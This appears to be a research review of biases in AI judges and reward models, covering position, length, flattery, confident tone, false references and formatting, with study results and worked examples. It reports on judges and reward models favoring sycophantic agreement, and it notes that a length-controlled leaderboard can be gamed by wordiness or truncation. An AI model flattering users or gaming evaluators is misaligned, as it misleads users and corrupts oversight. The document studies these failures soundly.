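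| Judge | Average bias, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
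| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

Of the 21 judges, Qwen 3 8B had the highest average bias and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest, at 0.002. Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias was more than 60 times as high as Pro's. Model size may not fully explain this difference, because the researchers allowed Pro a little reasoning before its verdict and Flash none. GPT-5.4-mini had a much lower average bias than the full GPT-5.4 but changed slightly more of its verdicts, so an evaluator choosing between them by average bias alone would have picked the less stable judge.

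JudgeBench, a harder test than MT-Bench, separates the judges more clearly. Llama 3.3 70B looks fairly steady on MT-Bench, but on JudgeBench it changed a quarter of its verdicts when the order of the answers changed. The two strongest judges changed a smaller share of their verdicts on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

Norman and colleagues define bias as the distance between the first slot's share of wins and one half. Leaving ties aside, this can't be more than half the share of changed verdicts. Judge N, for example, changes 20% of its verdicts and has a bias of 0.10. But Qwen 3 8B's published bias, 0.192, is about as large as its share of changed verdicts. The published averages in the table are most likely the gap between the two slots' shares of wins, which is twice the bias as they define it. This doesn't affect the ranking, but anyone comparing these numbers with another study's could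 be off by a factor of two.

Shown each pair of answers in both orders, PRIMEAPE's twelve judges chose whichever answer came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 4.2%. Small models account for much of the preference for the first answer. Qwen2.5-7B chose the first answer both times in 45.7% of comparisons, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2.2%. GPT-5 favored the second answer, choosing it both times in 6.1% of comparisons and the first in 1.0%.

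Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, found that three recent judges favored the second answer. They took 27,734 pairs of answers from collections of human preferences and randomized the order within each pair, so an unbiased judge would choose the second answer about half the time. Gemini 3 Flash chose it 52.1% of the time, GPT-5.1 53.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 61.2%. Claude's rate is 11.2 points above half, which implies that order decided at least 22% of its verdicts, because it would have chosen the second answer in about half of those pairs anyway.

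In PRIMEAPE, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4 had no average lean. It's an earlier model, but the prompts and answers were different too, so it's hard to tell what caused the difference. A developer shouldn't rely on a bias figure from someone else's setup, even for a closely related model.

A large enough position bias can reverse the result of a comparison. *MEDit-Bench* (2026) had an AI judge compare video edits made by people with edits made by AI systems. The human edit won 55.6% of the time when it came first and 20.2% when it came second. Someone who always put the human edit first would have concluded that people were the better editors. Averaged over both orders, the human edits won 37.9% of the time.

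### Where order matters most

Order should matter most when the answers are close in quality, since even a slight bias toward one position can then decide the verdict. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in more than 150,000 judgments by 15 models. The quality gap between answers strongly affected position bias, while the length of the text had very little effect.

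But part of this result follows from how Shi and colleagues measured the quality gap. They estimated it from the judges' own verdicts and counted each changed verdict as half a win for each model. If a judge changes many verdicts, the two models it compares will look close in quality whether or not they are. The pattern is probably real, but a fair test would take the quality gap from human ratings.

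Position bias also depends on what the judge is asked. On the same pairs of answers, PRIMEAPE's judges favored the first slot by 20 percentage points when asked which answer was more relevant, but by only 6 when asked which sounded more natural. In OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), the favored slot depended on the feature the judge was asked about and on the wording. Some judges may favor the letter "A" rather than the first slot. Swapping the letters without moving the answers would show which.

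It's less clear whether a judge should reason in writing before it answers. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that judges comparing pairs had fewer extreme swings between the two orders when they answered directly, although the average swing was sometimes larger. The extreme swings may come from the same overconfidence after reasoning that led Bai and colleagues to clamp their labels. If the order influences the reasoning, an overconfident judge can go from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other when they are swapped.

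Rating answers one at a time doesn't avoid order effects completely, because the rubric has an order too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) rearranged the five score descriptions in a rubric and found that judges favored certain places in the list, though the places differed between judges. Balancing the arrangements improved agreement with people in 8 of 12 tests and never clearly reduced it. It mainly helped the judges with the strongest bias.

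### What swapping repairs and what it costs

Suppose Judge N compares a new model with an old one, and the new model's answers always come first. In a single run, the new model wins all 20 pairs that order decides. Randomizing the order within each pair would give each model about 10 of them. That would remove the unfair advantage, but those 20 labels would be no better than coin flips.

The usual repair is to judge every pair in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts conflict. This takes 200 calls to the judge instead of 100, and it turns the 20 pairs into ties. Whether the labels become more accurate depends on how many of those pairs really are ties. Say that experts agree with 70 of Judge N's 80 steady verdicts:

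| What experts think of the other 20 pairs | Correct in one random order | Correct after swapping |
|---|---|---|
| 12 are ties and 8 have a winner | 74 | 82 |
| All 20 have a winner | 80 | 70 |

In the first row, swapping the order of the answers gains the 12 real ties and loses the 4 winners that the judge would have picked by luck. The second row has no real ties to gain, so swapping only loses 10 lucky picks.

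Real tests show both effects. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026; not the paper by Shi and colleagues) tested swapping with five judges. On MT-Bench, where people call many ties, swapping raised agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 points. On LLMBar, whose pairs each have one clearly better answer and one with superficial appeal, it lowered agreement by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Soumik therefore advises against swapping on data like LLMBar. That makes sense for anyone who needs a winner from every pair, but the scoring exaggerates the loss because it counts a tie as a complete miss, even though picking a winner at random would be right half the time.

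The difference is smaller when training a reward model. On average, a reward model learns the same thing from a coin flip as from a label of 50%, only with more noise. Provided the answers appear in truly random order, a developer with a fixed budget might do just as well to judge twice as many pairs once each, and swap the answers in only a sample of them to track how often order changes the verdict.

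Neither method recovers a preference that the judge never reliably showed. When a judge calls a tie in both orders, it has at least rated the answers as equal. A tie recorded because its two verdicts conflict gives no information about which answer is better, and isn't good evidence that they are equal. The developer should store the two kinds of tie separately, and could then leave the second kind out of training or have people label those pairs.

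If the judge outputs probabilities, averaging them across both orders can preserve a weak preference. Lee and colleagues did this for their training labels. Suppose the judge gives the short painkiller answer a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. Comparing the two verdicts would produce a tie, but the average is 0.65, which still favors the short answer.

OpenAI's method in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* is stricter. For each possible verdict, it takes the lower of the probabilities from the two orders, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If a judge always gives the first slot 0.7, the second slot 0.1 and a tie 0.2, whatever the answers are, averaging over both orders gives each answer 0.4 and the tie 0.2. OpenAI's method gives each answer 0.25 and the tie 0.5, so a tie becomes the most likely verdict, as it should for a judge that ignores the answers.

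Having fewer conflicting verdicts to begin with is better still. With plain swapping, Claude Sonnet 4 ended up with ties on 32.8% of Soumik's MT-Bench pairs. A prompt that also asked for rubric scores and step-by-step reasoning cut ties to 12.5%, and agreement with people rose from 58.8% to 69.5%. Soumik also gave the judges pairs of identical answers, and their average lean toward one position never exceeded 0.04. This is a weak test, because a judge can detect that the two texts are the same.

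Swapping also leaves Judge N's 10 steady errors untouched. A judge that always picked the longer answer would pass the swap test perfectly.

### Whether labelers did the same

Human labelers may well have favored one position too, but most preference data can't show whether they did. PRIMEAPE's annotators preferred answer A in 58% to 64% of the verdicts that weren't ties, on every criterion except safety. Only one annotator labeled each pair, in one order, so the annotators may have favored whichever answer came first, or the better answers may have come first more often.

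The people who labeled *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a published collection of preference labels, leaned toward the second answer instead. *HelpSteer2-Preference* suggests that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that the answer people read last may have made a stronger impression, but it doesn't separate the two effects. In the data that Wedgwood and colleagues used, the answer people chose was in the second slot almost exactly half the time. The researchers shuffled the answers after people had judged them, so the share would have been about 50% however biased the labelers were.

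The swap test used on AI judges can also separate the effect of order from that of content in human labeling. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) describes a version for people that paired each set of 15 comparisons with the same 15 in reverse order. Such a test also needs some repeats in the original order, because people often change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. That figure comes from only 75 comparisons, so it could be off by about 10 points. If labelers changed 40% of their verdicts after a swap and 32% without one, order would explain only about 8 points.

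Without such a test, only the extreme cases are easy to place among the four outcomes. In PRIMEAPE, Qwen2.5-7B favored the first slot by 48 percentage points. The annotators' preference for answer A puts their own order bias at 28 points at most, unless the better answers tended to come second. Judges like this one therefore amplify the failure, or introduce it if labelers had no such bias. At the other extreme, swapping the answers changed 3.8% of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts on MT-Bench, about as many as changed between repeated runs. Order hardly affects that judge, so using it in place of labelers who had the bias would remove the failure.

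For the judges in between, the conclusion depends on how biased the labelers were, and a developer may be able to find that out from old records. If the labeling software randomized the order of the answers and logged which came first, the share of human verdicts that favored the first answer gives the labelers' average position bias without any new labeling.

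## Preference for longer answers

A judge that often picks the longer of two answers may be right to do so. A longer answer has room for more of what a rule asks for, such as steps, exceptions and warnings. If the user in the painkiller example takes blood thinners, the long answer's warning about stomach bleeding could be the most useful sentence. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) point out in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* that a fair rater should therefore take wordiness into account, unlike race or gender, which a fair rater ignores completely.

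Only an excessive preference for length is a failure, so the evaluator needs something to compare the judge with. Let L be the share of pairs in which a rater picks the longer answer, with a tie counting as half. There are two useful comparisons:

excess over content = L_judge − L_standard

excess over people = L_judge − L_people

L_standard is the share of pairs that the longer answer deserves to win. An expert panel can supply this figure, or the evaluator can write pairs with the same content at different lengths, so that L_standard is 50%. L_people comes from labelers who judged the same pairs.

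In the 100 invented painkiller pairs, the panel of doctors and pharmacists preferred the longer answer in 30, the labelers in 45, and the judge that amplified the labelers' bias in 60. A developer who only wants to replace the labelers needs to lower that judge's rate by 15 points, while one who wants the rule applied correctly needs to lower it by 30, to match the panel.

### People and early judges

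Human labelers also favor longer answers. In PRIMEAPE, Mikhailov and colleagues found that people's rate of preferring the longer answer averaged 60.2% over the five criteria and 67.8% for overall quality. The rate ranged from 52.7% in Norwegian to 77.0% in Hindi. It's hard to say how much of this preference is a mistake, because no expert panel judged the same pairs and many of the longer answers may have been better.

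Saito and colleagues made one of the first direct comparisons between people and judges. They gave GPT-4 pairs of conversations from a published collection of human preferences and asked which assistant was more helpful. GPT-4 usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer conversation. When people had chosen the shorter one, it often picked the longer one anyway. Saito and colleagues turned this into a score:

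length bias = P(judge disagrees, when people chose the shorter answer) − P(judge disagrees, when people chose the longer answer)

GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428, where 0 would mean that the judge disagreed equally often in both cases.

Suppose the painkiller judge picks the longer answer in 42 of the 45 pairs where labelers chose it, and in 18 of the 55 pairs where they chose the shorter one. The judge disagrees with the labelers in 7% of the first group and 33% of the second, and the difference gives a score of 0.26. Its overall agreement with them is 79%, which would look acceptable in a report.

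Careless labels can give even a perfect judge a high score. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70 of 100 pairs, and labelers pick the wrong answer 20% of the time, regardless of length. They will choose the longer answer 62 times and the shorter one 38 times. A judge that is always right will disagree with them in 6 of the 62 pairs and 14 of the 38, so its score will be 14/38 − 6/62 = 0.37 − 0.10 = 0.27, close to GPT-4's. It will also pick the longer answer 8 percentage points more often than the labelers, because random mistakes pull the share of longer answers they choose toward 50%. Having several people label each pair reduces the problem, since a majority makes fewer random mistakes than one person.

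The score also treats a five-word difference in length the same as a 300-word difference. Saito and colleagues therefore recommend plotting agreement against the difference in length as well.

### Length-controlled win rates

Developers compete for a judge's approval on AlpacaEval, an automatic test of chatbots. The judge, based on GPT-4 Turbo, compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, and the model's score is its share of wins. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the test's designers randomized the order of the answers but did not correct for length, because people had shown similar biases in the data the designers analyzed.

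That was a reasonable choice for a judge meant to imitate people. But once the test had a public leaderboard, developers could raise their scores by making their models wordier. Tatsu Lab cautioned on its *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* that the judges may favor models with longer outputs. Dubois and colleagues measured this effect by changing only the instructions to the baseline model. It won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when told to be as concise as possible, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

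Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. It fits this formula to the judge's verdicts:

P(model beats baseline) = σ(m + φ · tanh(d / s) + q)

Here σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. The term m is the difference in quality between the two models, and q adjusts for the difficulty of the question. The term d is the difference in length, s is its standard deviation, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less, since it equals 0.76 at a difference of one standard deviation and 0.96 at two. After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all the questions.

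Suppose m is −0.4, φ is 1.2 and q is zero, and the model's answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.91, and the model wins 63% of comparisons, compared with 40% without that term.

With the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% when told to be concise to 51.6% when told to be detailed. The gap narrowed less for some other models. Claude 2.1's range went from 9.2–24.4% to 18.2–30.3%, which reduced the gap from about 15 points to 12. Some of the remaining gap may reflect real differences in quality, since a model told to be concise may leave out something useful.

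The corrected ranking also came closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models. The rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though a difference this large could have arisen by chance (p = 0.07).

Setting the length term to zero makes sense if the judge should ignore length. A developer who wants to reproduce labelers' preferences could instead fit the same formula to the labelers' verdicts and use the resulting value of φ.

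### Why the 2026 results conflict

Two studies from 2026 give very different impressions of current judges. Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's verdict on MT-Bench, and found it was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They conclude that length bias needs less attention when judges compare pairs of answers under standard prompts, but caution that they tested only one such prompt.

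Mikhailov and colleagues found that ten of their twelve judges favored longer answers more than people did. These are the average shares for the longer answer:

| Criterion | People | Judges | Excess over people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 65.4% | 66.8% | +1.4 points |
| Naturalness | 59.4% | 65.9% | +6.5 points |
| Truthfulness | 57.2% | 63.4% | +6.2 points |
| Safety | 51.0% | 57.2% | +6.2 points |
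| Overall quality | 67.8% | 71.0% | +3.2 points |
| Average | 60.2% | 64.9% | +4.7 points |

For overall quality, the excess depended heavily on how much the answers differed in length. It was −0.2 points when the lengths differed by less than 25% and +9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other.

Some of the excess arises because the judges call ties less often than people do. People called nearly every safety pair a tie, so their share for the longer answer had to be close to 50%. But ties alone can't explain why the judges favored longer answers. When people called a tie and the judge named a winner, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. This looks like a preference for length, though the longer answers may have had small advantages that the annotators considered too minor to count.

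The studies measure length preference differently, but that probably isn't enough to explain the conflict. If every pair had the same gap in length, a rater who picked the longer answer in 60.2% of pairs would have a correlation of at least 0.20. A correlation of 0.011 would mean picking the longer answer about 50.6% of the time. So by Norman and colleagues' measure, even PRIMEAPE's human annotators would show a much stronger length preference than any of the 21 judges.

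A correlation of zero doesn't rule out bias either. A judge that picked the long answer in 50 of the 100 painkiller pairs would have a correlation of zero, even though the panel would have picked it only 30 times. Norman and colleagues cite Dubois and colleagues for their measure, but they use a plain correlation. Unlike the regression in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, it doesn't separate length from the quality of the model and the difficulty of the question.

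How Norman and colleagues combined the results from the two answer orders could also matter. Suppose a judge always picks the longer of two answers, one with 300 words and the other with 100. When the longer answer comes first, the length difference (first minus second) is +200 and the judge picks the first answer. When it comes second, the difference is −200 and the judge picks the second answer. The longer answer wins both times, so swapping the order doesn't hide the preference.

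But if the analysis keeps the difference at +200 for both runs and records only the winning slot, the first slot wins one run and loses the other at the same difference, so the two runs cancel out. A judge that always picked the longer answer would then have a correlation of zero.

Norman and colleagues don't explain how they combined the orders, so it isn't clear whether the runs cancelled out, but their correlations are small enough to give some reason to suspect it. With 2,391 pairs, a judge with no length preference would typically land about 0.02 above or below zero by chance. All 21 judges landed within about 0.01 of zero, and 17 were within 0.005. The judges saw the same pairs, so their chance errors would partly coincide, but results this close to zero are still surprising. If the runs did cancel out, only the few verdicts that changed with the order would affect the correlation,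 so we would expect tiny values.

Slot and length are easy to mix up. Soumik acknowledges making this mistake in an earlier analysis, which distorted the length results until a revision corrected them. Norman and colleagues plan to publish every verdict, so anyone will be able to check for this mistake by calculating the correlation separately for each order.

Mikhailov and colleagues' result is the better guide for now, because they compare judges with people on the same pairs and match each verdict to the actual answer before averaging the two orders. However, only one annotator labeled each pair, so random human errors may account for part of the excess, and the judges date from 2024 and 2025. Averaging the orders can also make a judge with strong position bias look better than it is. If a judge picks the first slot both times, the longer answer gets one win and one loss, which counts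 as 50%. Qwen2.5-7B did this constantly, so its excess of −1.9 points is little evidence that it ignores length.

### Separating padding from content

An evaluator can test for a length preference more directly by controlling what the extra words contain. Soumik did this with two sets of answer pairs. In the first, another model expanded 50 short answers without adding facts, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. In the second, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers from an average of 485 words to 182, so a good judge should prefer the complete version.

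On the padded pairs, Soumik subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter answer from the share for the longer one. Three of the judges also appear in both of the other studies:

| Judge | Padded pairs, Soumik | Excess over people, Mikhailov and colleagues | Correlation, Norman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +9.9 points | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +2.8 points | 0.0025 |
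| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +6.6 points | 0.0035 |

Llama clearly preferred longer answers in two of the columns and had the smallest correlation in the third. Claude favored longer answers more than people did but didn't favor padding. It may have given credit for extra content that PRIMEAPE's annotators cared less about.

The padded set is small, and each score could be off by up to about 0.28, so Claude's −0.12 is compatible with no preference. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the answer meant to be padded came out shorter than the original. When the choice was between a complete answer and a shortened one, all five of Soumik's judges preferred the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. A judge can therefore be good at spotting missing content and still reward padding.

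### Choosing a repair

The easiest fix is to tell the judge not to reward length, but this may not work, and other changes to the prompt can strengthen the preference for longer answers. Soumik didn't test such an instruction, but did test the combined prompt, with rubric scores and step-by-step reasoning, that had raised Claude's agreement with people. On the padded pairs, that prompt moved four of the five judges toward the longer answer. Claude went from −0.12 to +0.14, and GPT-4o from −0.04 to +0.28. These shifts are uncertain because there were so few pairs, but they're a reason to check for length preference again after improving anything else.

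A rule that describes content is probably safer than one that mentions length. For the painkiller question, the rule could require the answer to state early whether most adults can combine the drugs, and give credit for a warning only if the warning could change what the user does. The long answer then gets no credit for repeating its advice to see a doctor. The developer can compare the old and new rules on both kinds of test pairs. The new rule overcorrects if it stops the judge from favoring padding but also makes the judge miss shortened answers.

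Another repair is to compare only answers of similar length. The PRIMEAPE results suggest this would work, since judges rating overall quality favored longer answers no more than people did when the lengths were within 25% of each other. But it would discard many useful pairs, including the painkiller one, and the remaining labels would reveal little about how long an answer should be. A developer with some money for human labeling could give the judge the pairs of similar length and send people those in which one answer is at least twice as long as the other.

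Statistical control for length keeps all the pairs. Dubois and colleagues designed their method to correct a model's overall win rate, but a developer could try a similar correction on individual labels. Suppose the judge gives the long painkiller answer a 0.70 probability of being better. In the Bradley-Terry formula, that corresponds to a difference of 0.85 between the two answers' scores. If the fitted length term for this pair is 0.60, subtracting it leaves 0.25, which gives a corrected label of 0.56.

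The fitted length term can also include the effects of features that accompany length. Long answers often have more headings and lists, and Soumik found that most judges strongly preferred formatted text to plain prose with the same content. Adding formatting to the regression would help separate its effect from that of length. The right correction may also depend on the kind of question. When Saito and colleagues had GPT-4 compare answers to three creative-writing prompts, the relationship between length and preference differed by prompt.

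If longer answers in the data tend to be more complete, the correction can remove credit for real quality along with the bias. The regression attributes part of the value of that completeness to length and subtracts it from every long answer, whether the extra words are repetition or a dose limit that the short answer left out. A developer could deliberately exploit this confusion by cutting short a model's answers to questions it handles badly, so that the regression attributed the poor results to length. To prevent this, Dubois and colleagues added a mild penalty on φ, which makes the formula attribute poor results to the model before it attributes them to length.

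A corrected judge can pick the long answer as often as the panel did and still pick it in the wrong pairs. The painkiller judge, for example, might pick the long answer in 30 of 100 pairs, as the panel did, but agree with the panel on only 18 of those 30. Its excess over content would be zero, although it would have rejected 12 long answers that deserved to win and accepted 12 that didn't. A developer should therefore check the corrected judge pair by pair, starting with pairs where the short answer leaves out something the user needs.

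## Flattery, confident tone, false references and refusals

Suppose the user in the painkiller example writes, "I'm sure you can't take these two together, right?" One answer warmly agrees, and the other says that most healthy adults can take them together. The written rule gives no credit for agreeing with the user, but a rater who doesn't know the facts may still be swayed by agreement or a confident tone.

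### Confident answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how a confident tone affects the errors people report. The researchers gave chatbots hidden instructions to answer either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers checked a subset themselves. Crowdworkers reported too few factual errors overall, especially in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

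A bad first impression may also have affected the error marks. In a separate check, Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some answers to a different question. The crowdworkers marked these as less factual, although their instructions were to judge whether the statements were true regardless of the question. Telling labelers to check the facts may therefore not be enough to make them judge accuracy separately from their general impression.

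A recent reward model trained on the preferences of people resembling ordinary ChatGPT users has a similar leaning. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, the OpenAI post that introduced ARGO, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for a rubric that would reproduce the model's choices. The rubric they found favored a confident tone and valued concrete content highly even when it contained small inaccuracies.

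Neither study tested how an AI judge responds to a confident tone. A developer can test this by writing a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, each in a confident and a cautious version. If the judge picks the correct answer 90% of the time when the tones match, but only 70% when only the incorrect answer is confident, the difference in tone lowers its accuracy by 20 percentage points. The test should include questions that the judge can't answer by itself, because on those it is in much the same position as the crowdworkers.

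The most direct comparison of people and AI judges is about vague answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then rewrite the result to remove that feature. They compared the two rewrites so that both answers had been through the same process. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The AI judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On research questions, the AI judges chose vague answers much more often than people did. Vague answers may appeal to them because they make few claims that a rater could catch as wrong.

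### Agreeing with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They collected 266 misconceptions and produced answers that either agreed with the user or corrected the mistake. The agreeable answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers generated 4,096 candidates for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair. They tended to prefer a correction that explained the mistake, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize.

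The reward model used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness, scoring the agreeable answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeable answer higher 45% of the time. Its training data combined human labels for helpfulness with AI labels for harmlessness, so this result doesn't show which kind of label was responsible.

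Bharadwaj and colleagues found a much larger difference between people and AI judges. Their questions expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The AI judges chose the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, and people chose it about 50% of the time. If flattery adds nothing to an answer, an unbiased judge would also choose the flattering one 50% of the time, and the AI judges introduced this failure.

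Ties may account for part of this gap. People could declare a tie, which the analysis counted as not choosing the flattering answer, while the judges apparently had to pick a winner. If people had chosen the flattering answer in 50 pairs, the plain one in 30 and a tie in 20, their rate would be 50% with ties included and 62.5% without them. The higher figure would still be well below the judges' rate, but it would mean that people somewhat preferred flattery too.

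The same study tested four reward models. They chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with people on 40.6% of the pairs, compared with about 50% for random choice. Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the models on pairs in which an answer with the unwanted feature always lost. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness but rose to 44.4% for flattery. A developer who wants to match labelers should measure the bias first, because a standard fix can make a model disagree with them more.

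It isn't clear that human labels teach models to flatter. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't a failure. They had an AI grader rate how far each answer in three human preference datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim was valid. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user in 35.5% of pairs and the one that agreed less in 24.9%. This gap of 10.6 points was the largest of the three, compared with 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries.

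Much, but not all, of this preference was for agreeing with valid claims. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap in favor of agreement was still 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favored disagreement. Chatbot Arena's voters choose between replies to their own messages, so they may dislike being corrected. Labelers hired to judge other people's conversations may show less of this bias, and an AI judge replacing them would have to show less of it too to match them.

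A judge can also favor flattery because its rubric rewards it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric penalized answers that "challenge the user's position". The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user had the facts wrong. A judge that prefers the agreeable painkiller answer under such a rubric is applying it correctly.

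They then trained a small Llama model on verdicts from these rubrics. It agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test questions, compared with 36.9% when the rubrics favored the opposite values and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked 20 values likely to produce it. With 20 values picked at random, the effect went in both directions.

The developer can fix this by specifying in the rule where support should stop, for example by requiring the answer to correct a false claim before it reassures the user. The developer should test the new wording on cases where the user is right as well as cases where the user is wrong, because a judge that always prefers disagreement would pass a test made up only of the latter.

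### References, source labels and lists

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, added invented references to answers and counted how often the judge's verdict changed. They also repeated comparisons without changing anything, as a baseline:

| Judge | Verdicts changed after adding a false reference | Verdicts changed on a plain repeat |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33.8% | 9.4% |
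| Qwen2 | 22.1% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 7.5% |
| GLM-4 | 20.4% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Claude 3.5 | 13.5% | 8.5% |

The false references clearly affected ChatGPT, but GPT-4-Turbo changed about as many verdicts without them as with them. The reference test used only 150 pairs, so differences of a few points mean little. The table doesn't show whether verdicts moved toward the answer with the reference. In the examples Ye and colleagues examined, though, the judge gave the citation as a reason. Invented books and quotations had more effect than invented web addresses. The study tested old models and did not compare them with human labelers.

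Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, compared AI judges with people, using real citations. They analyzed 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions, which researchers had judged with access to the cited sources and four open models judged from the text alone. The analysis adjusted for length and for how much content was unique to each answer.

Increasing the variety of sources by one standard deviation raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 points with people and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the judges. People preferred fewer citations in total. One judge, Skywork-Critic, penalized extra citations far more than people did, and two others showed no clear preference. The judges couldn't check whether any source supported the claim it was cited for, so they were probably rewarding the appearance of careful research. A developer could give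 the judge the cited passages, instruct it to credit a reference only if the passage supports the claim, and test it with some false references.

Labels saying who wrote an answer, or when, can also change a verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached such labels to answers and then swapped them. On factual questions, GPT-4o's verdicts shifted by 30 points toward whichever answer was dated 2025 rather than 1950. It also favored answers labeled as human-written, and the label "expert" had an even stronger effect. This is easy to fix, since developers can usually remove the labels before the judge reads the answers.

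Models and people seem to share a preference for lists. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models and people chose the version formatted as a list about equally often. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) found that, in three datasets, a rule to choose the answer with a numbered list matched people's choices in 62% to 73% of the pairs where it applied. Replacing labelers with a judge probably won't remove this preference, so a developer who wants plain prose should say so in the rules.

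### Searching for preferences nobody listed

Rewriting answers to change one feature at a time can establish what causes a verdict, but only for features that someone thought to test. A developer can find others by starting with the verdicts and inferring which features they favor. The toolkit *Feedback Forensics* (2025) does this for personality traits, measuring which ones a set of preference labels encourages.

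Inverse Constitutional AI produces written rules that might explain a set of verdicts on pairs of answers. A language model reads the pairs and verdicts and proposes rules, such as choosing the more polite answer. The program groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining rule to the pairs, and the program keeps the rules that best predict the original verdicts. The rule of choosing the more general and vague answer failed this test. It matched only 26% to 30% of people's choices where it applied, so people mostly rejected such answers.

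A developer replacing labelers with a judge could run this method on only the pairs where the two disagree, using the judge's choices as the verdicts. The surviving rules would describe features that the judge favors more than the labelers do. As Findeis and colleagues stress, such rules are only correlations, because several sets of rules can predict the same verdicts and the rater may have followed none of them. The developer should therefore check each suspicious rule by rewriting answers to change only the feature it describes.

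The model that tests the rules must also be able to apply rules it would normally reject. Findeis and colleagues checked this by reversing a set of human verdicts and extracting rules from the reversed data. With those rules, GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed verdicts, up from 27% without them. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same rules. A weak model could therefore discard rules that correctly describe the judge because it can't follow them.

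ARGO searches for a whole rubric at once. Besides reward models that judge chatbots, Sodhi and colleagues applied it to one that compares the appearance of web pages. The rubric ranked layout and typography above working features, and in one example the reward model had preferred the better-looking page even though its buttons were broken. But a single rubric can miss preferences that vary by topic. The researchers also don't yet know whether deleting a criterion from the rubric would remove that preference from a model trained on it.

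Wedgwood and colleagues started without any proposed rules. They converted the two answers in each pair into lists of numbers that represent meaning, and subtracted one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes data using a few features at a time, then learned 32 recurring kinds of difference. GPT-5.1 described each kind after reading the five pairs where it was strongest. Another model checked the descriptions against 100 new pairs, and 18 of the 32 passed.

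The researchers estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, adjusting for length. All three judges (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) favored answers built on concrete structures and measurable steps, while people favored flexibility and accepting uncertainty. Both people and the judges tended to prefer answers about emotions and empathy to those about personal growth and resilience, but this preference was weaker among people, by at least seven points.

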